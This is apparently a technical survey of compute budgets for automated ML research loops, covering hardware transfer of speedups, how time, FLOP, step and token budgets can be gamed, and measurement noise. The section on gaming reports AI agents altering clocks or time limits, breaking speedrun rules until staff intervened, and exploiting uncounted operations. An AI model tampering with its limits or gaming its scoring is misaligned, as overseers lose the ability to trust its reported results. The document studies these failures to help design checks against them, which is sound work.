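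Dividing a chip's peak FLOPs per second by its memory bandwidth gives the number of FLOPs an operation must do per byte to keep the arithmetic units busy. This is about 295 on the H100 and 37 on the H20, so an operation that does 100 FLOPs per byte is limited by memory bandwidth on the H100 and by arithmetic speed on the H20.

Suppose a training step takes one second on an H100, with 0.6 seconds limited by arithmetic and 0.4 by memory traffic. If both parts run at the chips' full rates, the arithmetic takes about 4.0 seconds on an H20 and the memory traffic about 0.34. Two edits then change places:

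| Edit | Time saved on the H100 | Time saved on the H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the memory traffic | 20% | 4% |
| Cut the arithmetic by a quarter | 15% | 23% |

Lengthening the runs on the H20 would not restore the H100's ranking, because the two chips disagree about the relative cost of the edits.

*InfraRSI* reports changes that speed up training on one GPU and slow it down on another. The training runs had to keep the model, the data and the tokens per update the same, so a change could help only by making training faster.

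| Change | Effect on speed, H20 | Effect on speed, H100 or H200 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic (FP8) | +58% | +30% (H200) |
| Splitting each matrix between two GPUs | +24% | −4% (H100) |
| FP8 in the attention layers | +6% | −8% (H200) |
| Compilation | +20% to +29% | +5% to +10% |
| Faster routing and grouped arithmetic for a model with experts | +92% | +85% to +110% (H200) |

Splitting a matrix between two GPUs halves the arithmetic each one does, but they then have to exchange results. The split saves time overall on the H20, where arithmetic is slow, but not on the H100, where the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic avoided. FP8 attention is slower than 16-bit attention on the H200 because converting numbers to 8 bits takes time and the chip has a very fast 16-bit routine, FlashAttention-3.

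All three GPUs belong to the same Nvidia generation, so differences between generations could be larger. Some of the effects depend on the set-up. In one H200 configuration, for example, compilation gave a 40% gain because it also combined communication between GPUs. But the last row of the table shows that a large gain can carry over almost unchanged when both machines have the same bottleneck.

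Designers of neural networks for phones faced this problem well before automated experiment loops. ProxylessNAS, a 2019 method by Cai, Zhu and Han, searched for image classifiers scored partly by their latency on a particular device. It produced different networks for a GPU, a CPU and a phone, and a network designed for one device was slower than necessary on the others. Those searches concerned the speed of finished models. In an autoresearch run, training speed also determines how much the model learns, so hardware can affect the score in two ways.

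### A smaller batch on an RTX 5090

In *Bilevel Autoresearch*, Qu and Lu (2026) ran Karpathy's benchmark on the RTX 5090, a consumer GPU with 32 GB of memory. They kept the 300-second limit and the default model size, and gave each search 30 experiments. The largest gain came from cutting the batch size from 2^19 tokens to 2^18 or 2^17.

They were meant to compare search methods, and most of the methods failed to find this change reliably. The first version was a plain loop that resembled autoresearch. The second also reviewed the results after every five experiments, froze settings that had stopped helping and suggested others. The third added to this by letting the language model write new Python code for choosing experiments, and the fourth kept the code-writing but dropped the reviews. The table shows how much each version improved BPB in three searches.

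| Search method | First search | Second search | Third search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.011 |
| With reviews | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| With reviews and new search code | 0.065 | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| With new search code only | 0.001 | 0.063 | 0.039 |

Of the twelve searches, only the four that cut the batch size gained 0.039 or more. DeepSeek's chat model tended to try a larger batch first, which made the score worse. The plain loop then kept proposing the same few edits. The reviews made matters worse in one respect by freezing the batch size after the failed increase, which also ruled out a decrease.

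The new search code may have helped by forcing the agent to try neglected settings, but the evidence is mixed. In the version without reviews, the generated code never took effect properly, yet two of the three searches still reduced the batch size. With three searches per method, chance could explain much of the difference.

Qu and Lu attribute the gain to the hardware. The default batch size appears to suit an H100 running FlashAttention-3. Their RTX 5090 used a more general attention routine, and a smaller batch gave the model more updates in the time available.

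This can only be part of the explanation, because halving the batch also helped Karpathy's agent on an H100. The default batch was evidently too large for a five-minute run on either GPU. The slower set-up seems to change the size of the gain. Karpathy's 126-experiment session improved BPB by 0.028 in total, less than the batch change alone improved it on the RTX 5090. Qu and Lu did not run the same edit on an H100, so the comparison is indirect.

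These results fit fairly well with the view that using a slower chip is like shortening the run. The unmodified program scored between 1.094 and 1.114 on the RTX 5090, against 0.998 on Karpathy's H100. Chavarro Polania's ten-minute runs on an A100 scored in a similar range, and the larger batch worsened their scores by 0.035 on average. The RTX 5090 search that stopped at 2^18 tokens, the smaller batch size in Chavarro Polania's study, improved the score by 0.039. That figure covers the whole search and may include other small gains, but its closeness to 0.035 suggests that the value of a smaller batch depends more on how much training fits into the run than on the make of the chip.

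### Four programs moved from an A100 to an L40S

The same view fails in the most direct test of transfer. Chavarro Polania reran the four programs from the 60-minute comparison on an L40S, another Nvidia data-center GPU, using four random seeds for each program. The table gives BPB, with each program's rank in brackets.

| Program | A100, 10 minutes | L40S, 10 minutes | A100, 60 minutes | L40S, 60 minutes |
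|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight layers, intermediate width ratio | 1.0963 (3) | 1.1472 (1) | 0.9745 (1) | 1.0035 (1) |
| Winner of the step-by-step search | 1.0903 (2) | (3) | 0.9818 (2) | (3) |
| Best of the 16 combinations | 1.0889 (1) | 1.1751 (4) | 0.9843 (3) | 1.0361 (4) |
| Control | 1.1403 (4) | 1.1569 (2) | 1.0016 (4) | 1.0113 (2) |

At 60 minutes, the eight-layer program was the best on both machines, and it kept its lead at 12 and 24 hours. The rest of the ranking differed between the machines. The control came last on the A100 but beat both six-layer programs on the L40S. At ten minutes, the best program on the A100 was the worst on the L40S.

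Short runs on the A100 had seemed a reliable way to rule out bad settings, and the control stayed last there for 24 hours. But an agent that applied that result to the L40S would have discarded the second-best of the four programs. The control's advantage over the search winner did shrink in long runs, to 0.003 after 24 hours on the L40S, though this is based on only two runs per program.

The success of the larger model at ten minutes is harder to explain. The best of the 16 combinations scored 1.1751 after ten minutes on the L40S, worse than its 1.1603 after five minutes on the A100. For this program, ten minutes on the L40S achieved less than five on the A100. The eight-layer model trailed the six-layer one by nearly 0.02 after five minutes on the A100, so it should also have trailed after ten minutes on the L40S, but it led by 0.028.

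Uneven slowdowns do not easily explain this result because, judging by their parameter counts, the eight-layer model and its six-layer rivals are equally wide, so the larger one mainly adds two more layers of the same operations. The operating system changed along with the GPU, from Windows on the A100 machine to Linux on the L40S machine, and so did the software that executed the model. For this reason, Chavarro Polania presents the rerun as a limited check of portability. A run on an A100 under Linux would show how much of the reversal came from the chip, and the number of tokens each program processed would show whether speed was involved.

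People who move a program to another machine usually change the software too. The L40S result is therefore a realistic warning for them, whichever part of the set-up caused it, though it is weak evidence about the L40S itself.

### Putting speedrun records on one clock

Researchers who compare agents with the NanoGPT speedrun's human records need times from the same hardware. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, gave agents one record's training script and asked them to match the improvement in the next. They score an agent by the fraction of the human speedup it recovers:

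fraction recovered = (old record's time − agent's time) ÷ (old record's time − new record's time)

A small difference between machines can change this fraction a lot. Suppose a new program lowered the record from 200 to 195 seconds, and an agent reproduces that program exactly on a cluster that is 2% slower. The agent's run takes 198.9 seconds, so compared with the published times, it appears to have recovered 22% of the speedup instead of all of it.

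To avoid such errors, Zhao and colleagues reran every human record three times on their own cluster. The new times followed the published ones closely, except for the record that came from upgrading PyTorch. It showed no improvement because they had run the earlier records on the newer version too, so they left it out of the benchmark's tasks.

Relative times therefore held up well between two clusters. But both used eight H100s, the hardware the contributors had written the programs for, so the result isn't evidence about other chips. It does show that a software update can remove a gain even on the same hardware. An agent that found the PyTorch upgrade would have saved time only for people on the old version.

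*Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* describes a further departure from the original conditions, rerunning past speedrun records on eight A100s to make their times comparable with those of new programs. The reruns supplied starting points for an agent and did not test whether the records kept their order on the A100s.

Some gains probably would not carry over to an A100, which cannot do FP8 arithmetic in hardware or run FlashAttention-3. The agent's instructions include warnings about both limits and a requirement to avoid or replace any FP8 code. A record that saved time by moving the output layer to FP8 would lose that saving on an A100. The study also times each run from launch to exit, which would make records with long compilation times look worse than before. A program's position in a list of records therefore depends on both the hardware and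 the timing method.

### Which gains should carry over

The time a program needs to reach a given loss is the number of tokens it needs divided by its throughput. Throughput depends on the machine, but the number of tokens depends mostly on the program, as long as the batch size and number format stay the same. This suggests sorting an agent's improvements by whether they reduce the tokens needed or increase throughput.

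| Source of the gain | Examples | What to expect on another GPU |
|---|---|---|
| A feature of the chip or its software | FP8 arithmetic; an attention routine for one GPU generation; a library upgrade | The gain can shrink, vanish or become a loss, and the program may not run |
| The amount of training that fits into the time limit | Batch size; depth; length of the attention window | The best value moves with throughput, so the setting needs retuning |
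| Fewer tokens for the same loss | A missing scale factor in attention; better initial weights; a better optimizer | Most of the saving in tokens should remain in runs of similar length |

The 11% saving in training time that Karpathy's agent achieved on nanochat came mostly from an 8.4% cut in tokens and partly from faster processing. On a GPU where the faster code made no difference, the saving would be only 8.4%.

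Some changes belong in more than one row. The hypothetical optimizer that needs 15% fewer steps but makes each one 25% slower does worse under a time budget. On a GPU with faster matrix calculations, it still needs 15% fewer steps, but each one is only 10% slower, so it does better under a time budget, taking 6.5% less time overall.

An automated loop can partly judge from its own logs whether a gain will carry over to other hardware. If an edit raises throughput but leaves the loss at equal tokens unchanged, its benefit depends on the machine. An edit that lowers the loss at equal tokens is more promising, but testing it at one run length can't show whether the gain will last in longer runs. For example, a smaller batch lowers the loss at equal tokens in a short run, but a faster GPU would process more tokens in the same time, and the gain may not last that long.

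Memory is another limit, which token counts and throughput don't measure. The reference program of Auto-Research Arena uses almost 44 GiB, more than an RTX 5090 has. An agent can often reduce memory use by splitting each step into more, smaller batches. Other cases need several changes at once. In one test of *InfraRSI* on eight H200s, storing intermediate results instead of recalculating them would have saved time but needed 18 GiB more memory than was available. Switching off a different optimisation freed 14 GiB. Together with compilation and new attention code, the two changes made training 2.75 times as fast. On a GPU with more memory, storing the results might have worked on its own, and an agent that tests one edit at a time would have kept that change.

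### Whether other budgets avoid the problem

A FLOP budget gives a program the same number of training tokens on every GPU, as does a token or step budget if the batch size is constant. A slow chip therefore no longer pushes the search towards small models and small batches. The RTX 5090 and the H100 would train the reference program for the same number of steps, and the best batch size should be about the same on both.

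Hardware still has small effects on results when the budget is not measured in wall-clock time. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) reports that evaluation results on H100, H200 and B300 machines are not identical, so the models it compares directly all ran on the same type of machine. Hardware can also influence the search through the choice of batch size, as it probably did in the studies of Muon by Wen and colleagues and by Semenov and colleagues.

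Budgets that ignore speed create a larger difficulty when someone wants to use the winning program. None of the speedups measured in *InfraRSI* reduced the amount of training, so they would not have counted under a token or step budget on any GPU. Splitting a matrix between two GPUs also leaves the total arithmetic unchanged, but it makes the program faster on an H20 and slower on an H100. A search that ignores speed has no basis for choosing between the split and unsplit versions. Anyone who pays for GPUs by the hour would still have to find out after the search which version runs faster on their hardware.

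Postponing tuning for specific hardware can still be sensible. An agent that searches on a desktop GPU under a time limit spends part of its effort adapting the program to that GPU, and this effort is wasted if the final training run will use H100s. Under a token or FLOP budget, the agent would concentrate on changes that are more likely to help on the H100s too. A budget in reference system time can also avoid the waste, but only if the reference machine resembles the one that will do the final training.

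When the search and the final training use the same machine, no gains need to transfer, and Karpathy's five-minute limit works as intended. Otherwise, the agent needs measurements from the target machine, since language models are poor at predicting them. In *InfraRSI*'s tests, the models' predictions of which changes would speed up training had a weak to moderate negative correlation with the measured results. For one model on H200s, compilation was predicted to give a 2% gain but gave 55%.

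Results from other GPUs can still help on new hardware. On a nine-billion-parameter model and eight H100s, *InfraRSI* reached a 1.82x speedup when it started from results gathered on other types of GPU, and 1.70x when it started without any earlier results. The system treats the old results as suggestions. It measures a new baseline whenever a job moves to another machine, and reruns the best candidates against that baseline on the same GPUs before accepting any.

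## How each budget can be gamed

A budget limits one resource, so a program can improve its score by doing extra work that the budget does not count. This is often within the rules, as when a contest leaves compilation untimed and an entrant compiles for half an hour. An agent that raises its own time limit, however, has broken a rule. Honest mistakes in counting also distort results, because a search will favour whatever operations the budget undercounts.

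The table lists the main gaps and a rule that closes each one.

| Budget | Cost it can miss | Closing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Compilation and warm-up before the timer starts | Time them, or restrict compiler settings and warm up on dummy data |
| Time | Work that moves from training to evaluation | Limit evaluation time too, and include all work that reads the test text |
| Time | Overruns between checks of the clock | Stop the program from outside and report the actual time |
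| FLOPs | Table lookups, normalisation, optimizer updates, integer arithmetic | Trace the whole step, and cap time and memory |
| Steps | Larger batches, extra passes, slower updates | Fix the tokens and passes per step, and cap time |
| Tokens | Larger models and repeated text | Cap FLOPs or time, and state whether repeats count |
| Tokens | Longer tokens, or text from outside the permitted set | Fix the tokenizer and the data files |

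### Work before the timer starts

Until February 2025, the NanoGPT speedrun did not time the first ten steps of a run. The model learned from those steps, so every record included ten untimed updates. Jordan replaced them with a separate untimed warm-up on dummy data, which prepares the code without training the model. The first ten training steps are now timed, which adds 850 milliseconds to the recorded time.

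The compiler setting that Jordan banned at the same time took about 25 untimed minutes to save about 3 seconds, so the same compiled program would have to run about 500 times to make up for the compilation time. The 21st record had followed the rules, but the two changes together added 3.8 seconds to its time, more than the 3.5 seconds by which it had beaten the previous record.

Ordinary compilation is still untimed. It took about five minutes on the first run in early 2025, longer than the training itself, and takes about seven minutes according to a later version of Jordan's instructions.

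The timers in Autoresearch and Auto-Research Arena also skip early updates on real text, which is the gap that Jordan closed. Ten untimed steps hardly matter in a run of 761. But if an agent used four times as much text in each step, those ten steps would add about 5% to the training text.

Agents have sometimes altered clocks or time limits, so the timer should run in a separate process that the agent cannot edit. The timing method also needs checking even without tampering. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), which tests how well models write GPU routines, replaced the benchmark's timing method with an industry-standard one to get more reliable measurements.

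### A 60-second limit that lasted 120 seconds

In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) examine how their own AutoML system, Orcetra, beat two established systems, AutoGluon and FLAML. Each had a nominal search budget of 60 seconds per dataset, and the system with the best model won that dataset.

| | Orcetra | AutoGluon | FLAML | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time used | 120 s | 62 s | 70 s | – |
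| Wins on all 513 datasets | 57.1% | 21.6% | 10.9% | 10.3% |
| Wins on 143 of them, original test | 59.4% | 19.6% | 11.2% | 9.8% |
| Wins on the same 143, corrected test | 34.3% | 27.3% | 28.0% | 10.5% |

Orcetra checked the clock before it started each candidate model but never interrupted one, so a model that started at 59 seconds could run until it finished. Orcetra exceeded the limit on 78% of datasets and used more than twice the limit on half of them. The longest run took 1,351 seconds. FLAML also overran, by up to 629 seconds, because its limit does not cover fitting the final model.

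Running four jobs at once on a 20-core machine made the difference larger. Each model was set to use all the cores, so all the jobs slowed down. AutoGluon and FLAML tried fewer models as a result, while Orcetra took longer.

The comparison also had a fault unrelated to time. Orcetra scored every candidate on the test data and reported the best result, whereas its rivals chose a model using the training data and scored it on the test data only once. Some candidates do well on a particular test set by luck, and a longer search finds more of them. On classification tasks, the resulting advantage grew from 0.11 percentage points of accuracy after two candidates to 0.27 points after 80.

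For the corrected test, Zhang and Zhao set aside validation data for choosing the model, gave every job five dedicated cores, and ran Orcetra's search under an outside process that could stop it. Orcetra then beat FLAML on 73 datasets and lost on 62, and beat AutoGluon on 68 and lost on 62. Neither difference is statistically significant.

To isolate the effect of choosing models on the test data, they also scored the same searches both ways on 104 datasets. Orcetra won on 37.5% of the datasets when it chose models on the test data and 32.7% when it used the validation data, a difference of 4.8 percentage points. They attribute most of the remaining drop to unequal computing time.

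That explanation was reached partly by elimination, and one of their earlier results does not fit it well. In a 30-second contest that ran one job at a time, the median times were nearly equal, at 30.0 seconds for Orcetra and 31.3 for FLAML, but Orcetra still won on 78.4% of the datasets. Neither a typical overrun nor a 4.8-point advantage seems large enough to explain that win rate, so some of the original lead may have had another cause.

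A busy machine can distort a time-limited comparison even if no program changes. In a later run on 131 regression datasets, Orcetra's wins rose from 70 to 91, although its scores were identical on 117 of the datasets. The machine was under a heavier load, so the two rival systems completed fewer trials. Zhang and Zhao therefore advise against combining results from different runs unless every system was measured again.

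The outside process also failed to enforce the limit exactly, because it allowed a grace period. The median search took 68 seconds, and every search exceeded 60. Zhang and Zhao recommend reporting the actual time used, which adds one column to a table.

Autoresearch also checks its clock only between units of work, but its units are single training steps, so the overrun is usually small. The sample run stopped at 300.1 seconds. The overrun would grow if an agent made the steps much longer.

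A search budget counted in seconds can also reward quick failure, because a script that fails immediately uses almost none of it. In *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, the agent's reward is its score minus a time penalty. A script that crashes on its first line scores zero and has almost no time penalty, so it can earn a higher reward than an honest attempt whose time penalty exceeds its score. The study therefore treats every failure as having used the full time limit and subtracts an additional fixed penalty.

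### Parameter Golf and the evaluation clock

OpenAI (2026) ran the Parameter Golf contest from 18 March to 30 April 2026. Its record rules, which Mintlify describes, allowed ten minutes for training and another ten for evaluation. The training code and compressed weights had to fit into 16 million bytes, and the entry with the lowest bits per byte (BPB) on the FineWeb validation text won. The rules also discouraged trying many random seeds and submitting the luckiest run.

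OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants, most of whom used coding agents. The best score fell from 1.2244 to 1.0565.

Ten minutes was much more than a plain evaluation needed. *Parameter Golf*, a history of the contest by participant leon2k2k2k, estimates that the final program spent about 120 seconds on basic scoring. It used the other 480 for test-time training, in which a model learns from validation text it has already scored and so predicts later text better.

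*Record candidate* (codemath3000, 2026) documents how much the winning entry gained from the extra evaluation time. The entry's compressed model improved from 1.0691 under plain evaluation to 1.0565 with test-time training and a small aid based on repeated word sequences. Evaluation took 558 seconds on average, almost as long as training. OpenAI considers this kind of test-time training valid but says it needed careful review.

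The contest began without a complete set of rules for evaluation. According to leon2k2k2k, participants and organisers settled on four conditions along the way:

- A prediction may depend only on earlier tokens.
- The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1.
- The model must score a piece of text before learning from it.
- Each token gets only one score.

Entries that broke these conditions could still meet both time limits. *Record* (minh-stakc, 2026) adapted a model to each document over several passes and counted only the scores from the last pass. This lowered BPB from 1.1264 to 0.8186, but by the last pass the model had already learned from the text it was predicting. An organiser called the method "equivalent to training on test" and closed the entry.

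RoyiRa (2026), in *Record*, reported a score of 0.1003 bits per byte after 582 seconds of training and at most 593 seconds of evaluation. The model alone scored 1.127. The improvement came from a cache of phrases and n-grams (short token sequences) from text the program had already scored. An organiser disallowed the entry because the cache used the token it was supposed to predict when adjusting the probabilities, and because the probabilities did not sum to 1.

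Other entries had even less plausible scores. Two that OpenAI (2026) listed on 27 March had reported scores of 0.0881 and 0.00000035. A model would have to predict ordinary web text almost perfectly to achieve the second score.

Some participants thought their use of a loose rule was legal. Maio's *Return to the Competition* describes the organisers' decision of 27 March as a retroactive ban on n-gram caching, which put Maio's own score of 0.9642 at risk on the day it was announced. The organisers still allowed some uses of n-grams. The winning entry's n-gram aid relies only on earlier tokens and keeps the probabilities valid.

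A later group of entries calculated byte probabilities incorrectly. They combined the language model with PPM-D, a compression method that predicts one byte at a time, which required converting token probabilities into byte probabilities. For a token of n bytes with probability p, they used p^(1/n) for each byte. If four two-byte tokens each have a probability of 0.25 and start with different bytes, this formula gives each first byte a probability of 0.5, so the four add up to 2 instead of 1.

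*PPM-D byte-level scoring is not a valid probability distribution* (leon2k2k2k) identifies entries with this scoring error, including one of the participant's own. These entries claimed scores between 0.8 and 1.0. With the correct conversion, PPM-D gave no improvement over the language model alone.

### Which side of the clock

One dispute was about work done before the timer started. In *Record*, ndokutovich reported a BPB of 1.05851 with evaluation times of 553 to 576 seconds, under the limit of 600. Those times left out an earlier step, in which the program read through the validation text and prepared a table of n-gram hints for every position. By ndokutovich's own estimate, including this step would have raised the total to about 743 seconds.

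ndokutovich argued that preparing the hints was setup, like decompressing the model or compiling the code, neither of which the timer included. Moving the work inside the timer would not have changed a single prediction. Another participant replied that decompression and compilation do not read the validation text to prepare predictions. An accepted record from early April had also counted about 33 seconds of the same kind of work as evaluation.

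An organiser agreed with the second view and ruled that the entry was not a valid record. This decision implies that any work that depends on the test text counts as evaluation. The winning entry follows this rule, since its timed run includes preparing the hints.

The organiser was also concerned that the hints used information about the token to be predicted. leon2k2k2k had found good evidence of this. Tokens that continue a word made up 48% of the validation text but 100% of the positions where one kind of hint appeared. A program that saw only earlier tokens could not predict without error which tokens would continue a word. ndokutovich acknowledged both objections.

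The end of the training clock was also open to interpretation. After training, entrants compress the weights by storing them with fewer bits, which leon2k2k2k describes as happening after the clock stops. RoyiRa stopped training at 582 seconds to leave 18 for compression, while codemath3000 trained for 599.6 seconds and reserved half a second. At codemath3000's speed, the difference amounts to about 146 steps, or 3% of the run.

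OpenAI reports that when an entry that broke the rules scored unusually well, other agents sometimes adopted its ideas and built on them. An automated loop has the same weakness if it builds on whichever program has the best score.

### Operations outside the FLOP count

The FLOP track in Auto-Research Arena counts only the operations that its trace records. Agents took advantage of this, within the rules, by using table-lookup layers.

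Lookups can also help under other budgets. In the NanoGPT speedrun, adding tables of value embeddings cut the record from 4.66 to 4.41 minutes. A FLOP count would understate the memory and data movement these tables require, but the shorter time shows that they saved more time than they added on an H100.

Optimizer updates are also missing from the trace. For Muon, their size is easy to estimate from the code that Jordan gives. Muon runs five rounds of three matrix multiplications for each weight matrix. If the matrix is square with width n, each multiplication takes about 2n³ FLOPs, for a total of 30n³. Training the same matrix on a batch of B tokens takes 6n²B, so

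uncounted work ÷ counted work = 30n³ ÷ 6n²B = 5n ÷ B

At a width of 512, the optimizer's overhead is 0.5% with a batch of 524,288 tokens, which hardly matters, but it would be 16% with a batch of 16,384 tokens. A FLOP budget already favours small batches, and leaving out the optimizer's FLOPs favours them even more.

Normalisation adds little arithmetic but can add a lot of time. Counting n-grams uses mostly integer operations and memory access, so even a complete FLOP count would miss most of the work. One participant who repeated ndokutovich's evaluation found that preparing the hints took 172 seconds, and a FLOP budget would count almost none of that work.

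Even a trace that included normalisation and the optimizer would miss data movement and integer operations, so a FLOP budget also needs caps on time and memory.

### What fits inside a step

Under a step budget, an agent can do more work in each step. The rules of track 3 of the NanoGPT speedrun prevent the simplest ways to do this. For example, without the limit on passes per step, the extra forward passes in Schedule-Free AdamW v2 would not count against it, just as they don't in AlgoPerf's ranking by steps.

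The leading programs in Parameter Golf had 11 layers but ran three of them three times, for a total of 17 layer applications. This added no weights, so it used almost none of the contest's size limit. But it slowed every step, and the entrants switched it on only after 35% of the training time had passed. Under a step or token budget, they would have had no speed-related reason to wait.

Track 3 allows very slow optimizers, but agents have also broken the speedrun's actual rules. Prime Intellect's staff intervened around 100 times in the work of its two agents, mostly for routine checks but sometimes to stop rule-breaking.

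### What a token limit leaves open

A limit on tokens does not limit model size. The NanoGPT Slowrun contest provides 100 million distinct tokens, for which the Chinchilla guideline recommends a model with 5 million parameters, but the contest's baseline model is 540 times as large. Training such large models is the purpose of the contest, so it is not cheating.

A limit on distinct tokens lets a run train on the same text repeatedly without using more of its budget, while a limit on tokens consumed would count every repeat. According to qlabs-eng (2026), the first improvement on the Slowrun baseline came from shuffling the text before every pass, which lowered the loss from 3.402 to 3.376. A run limited to a single pass would have nothing to reshuffle.

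The amount of text a token covers can also change. Parameter Golf entrants increased the vocabulary from 1,024 tokens to 8,192, so each token covered more text on average. Under a token budget, a program could use the larger vocabulary to read more text within its limit. The designer can prevent this by fixing the tokenizer or counting bytes instead of tokens.

A run can also have a correct count but train on text that is not permitted. On the last day of Parameter Golf, several entrants reported scores as low as 1.043, well ahead of the best valid score of 1.058. leon2k2k2k traces the problem to a default setting in a data script that many entrants had copied. The validation set was the first 50,000 documents, but the script started the training set at document 10,000, so 80% of the validation documents were also in the training data. The organisers disqualified the affected entries, though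 most of the entrants had not known about the overlap.

### How an outsider can check each budget

Steps and tokens are the easiest to check because a training log records both, and anyone can repeat the run on a different GPU and get the same counts. But the entrant's own program writes the log, so the auditor also has to read the code and identify the data. Before accepting the winning Parameter Golf entry, an organiser used its logs to confirm the number of training files, the 47,851,520 validation tokens and the settings for the hints.

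An auditor needs the code and an agreed counting rule to check FLOPs, but not the original hardware or a full run. Tracing one step is enough if every step does the same work. The Parameter Golf programs that switched on repeated layers partway through would need one trace before the switch and one after, plus the number of steps in each phase.

Time is the hardest budget to check, because the auditor has to repeat the run on the same hardware and software. The participant who repeated ndokutovich's evaluation measured 581.6 seconds, against 575.9 in the original. That 1% difference could push an entry that finished in 595 seconds over the limit. *MLPerf Training* deals with this by having entrants submit their code, a full description of the hardware and software, and time-stamped logs, all of which other people review before publication (*MLPerf Training Benchmark*, 2019).

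The budgets that are easiest to verify tend to leave out the most. A step count is easy to verify, but it doesn't measure almost anything that happens inside a step. A timer that runs from launch to exit includes lookups, optimizer updates, compilation and extra passes, whatever an agent calls them. Time is therefore the safest of the four budgets for a search on one machine, where the timing can be checked on the same hardware.

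OpenAI reproduced every entry on its record leaderboard, but it sometimes received hundreds of submissions a day and needed an AI system to flag suspicious ones for human review. A single automated loop produces far less to check. In Karpathy's 126-experiment session, the agent kept 23 changes, so a person could read each one and rerun the final program with a separate timer.

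## How measurement noise limits what each budget can show

Two runs of the same program rarely get exactly the same score. One cause is the random seed, the number from which a program generates its starting weights and other random choices. The seed affects the final loss whether the budget is in seconds, FLOPs, tokens or steps. The other main cause is the speed of the machine. This matters only under a time budget, where a slower run completes fewer steps, because the other budgets allow the same amount of training in every run.

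### How large the noise is

Chavarro Polania ran the same programs with several seeds, so the screening study can be used to estimate the noise in an autoresearch loop. The best program at ten minutes averaged 1.0889 BPB over five seeds, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0857 to 1.0920. For five runs, half the width of such an interval is 2.776 × s ÷ √5, where s is the standard deviation between runs. This half-width is 0.0031, so s is about 0.0025 BPB. The table applies the same method to other run lengths and to the worst program.

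| Standard deviation between seeds (BPB) | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the 16 combinations | 0.0062 | 0.0025 | 0.0008 |
| Worst of the 16 combinations | 0.052 | 0.014 | – |

With so few runs, these estimates are rough. The true value for the 0.0025 estimate could be from about 0.0015 to 0.0073. But the noise clearly shrinks in longer runs, and the worst program is much noisier than the best.

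Variation in machine speed added little noise in Chavarro Polania's study. Repeated runs with the same seed and time limit had a standard deviation of 0.0001 to 0.0007 BPB. That spread includes the effects of any variation in speed and of small rounding differences that arise when a GPU adds numbers in a different order.

On a less steady machine, variation in speed could affect scores as much as variation in the seed. The best program's scores at 5, 10 and 60 minutes imply that 1% more training at around ten minutes lowers BPB by 0.0006 to 0.001. A slowdown of about 2.5% to 4% would therefore raise BPB by one standard deviation of seed noise.

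Dedicated machines can be much steadier than that. *SP8192 + GPTQ Embeddings + Depth Recurrence + MuonEq-R + SDClip* (2026), a record entry in Parameter Golf, lists runs of 4,986, 4,988 and 4,989 steps under the same time limit, a spread of 0.06%. Its scores had a standard deviation of 0.0007 BPB over five seeds, so something other than speed must have caused nearly all of the variation. On a shared machine, a busy period can slow several runs in a row, and repeating only the candidate during that period would not average out the slowdown. Alternating runs of the candidate and the reference program would expose both to similar conditions.

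### The luckiest of 100 runs

Suppose an agent tests 100 changes that have no effect, with one ten-minute run each. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations better than the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.0025 BPB, the luckiest change would therefore appear to improve BPB by about 0.006. That is as large as the 0.0059 effect of model width that Chavarro Polania measured at ten minutes.

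Autoresearch keeps any change that beats the best score so far. If no change has any effect, the second run has a one-in-two chance of being the best so far, the third has a one-in-three chance, and so on. Over 100 runs, including the reference program's, the agent would keep about four changes on average (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100).

Karpathy's 126-experiment session did far better than this. The agent kept 23 changes, of which chance would account for only four or five, and improved BPB by 0.028. The noise was probably also smaller than in Chavarro Polania's ten-minute runs, because five minutes on Karpathy's H100 got about as far as an hour on the slower set-up. At 60 minutes, the four programs in that study had a typical standard deviation of 0.0012, so the luckiest of 100 useless changes would appear to gain about 0.003. Most of the session's total gain is therefore real, but some of the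 smaller gains may be noise.

A lucky score also makes later improvements harder to detect. If the current best program's score is 0.006 better than its true average, a change with a true gain of 0.002 needs 0.004 of luck to beat it. That is 1.6 standard deviations, which has about a 5% chance of happening in one run. Rerunning the current best program and using its average score would reduce this problem.

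Noise also affects the reversal between ten-minute and 60-minute runs. At ten minutes, the best of the 16 combinations led the winner of the step-by-step search by 0.0014 BPB, less than one standard deviation, and the search winner's score came from a single run. Their order at ten minutes is therefore uncertain, while the larger model's lead at 60 minutes is much better established.

### Why a fixed seed is not enough

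Chen and colleagues use seed 42 for every run in Auto-Research Arena. A fixed seed makes repeats of one program nearly identical, but it does not remove the noise from comparisons between different programs. The seed only determines a sequence of random numbers. If an edit adds a layer or resizes a matrix, the program uses those numbers differently and starts from different weights. Even with the same starting weights, an edit to the optimizer changes the first update, and the difference can grow over later steps.

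In a test of six programs with five seeds and three run lengths, Chavarro Polania separated the variation common to all runs with a given seed from the remaining variation. By a rough calculation from those results, about a quarter of the seed-related variance was common to all the programs, so using the same seed for two programs would reduce the noise in the difference between them by only about an eighth. The noisiest programs influence this estimate the most.

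Prime Intellect reports that in 42 of about 100 agent runs on the NanoGPT speedrun's step-counting track, the agent discovered that training runs with the same seed vary much less than those with different seeds. Several models then started comparing programs on a shared seed, which let them detect smaller differences with the same compute. The track fixes the model being trained, the data and the batch size, so two candidate programs can often start from the same weights and train on the same text. Sharing a seed should help more when the edits are small.

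Results from a single seed can also look more certain than they are. In fixed-seed runs with the smaller batch size, a longer learning-rate decay appeared to improve BPB by 0.0028 at ten minutes, with an interval from 0.0015 to 0.0041. In the full set of 16 combinations with five seeds each, the estimated gain was 0.0013, with an interval from a gain of 0.0052 to a loss of 0.0026. The two sets of runs do not test exactly the same programs, but Chavarro Polania warns that the fixed-seed intervals probably understate the uncertainty.

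Measurement noise also makes a quality threshold unreliable. In one of the shorter Auto-Research Arena searches, the smallest model had a BPB of 1.0497, just under the limit of 1.05. If the seed noise is about 0.0025, the same program could exceed the limit on nearly half of other seeds.

### Rules for accepting an improvement

Contests use repeated runs to keep lucky entries off their leaderboards, but their rules test different things.

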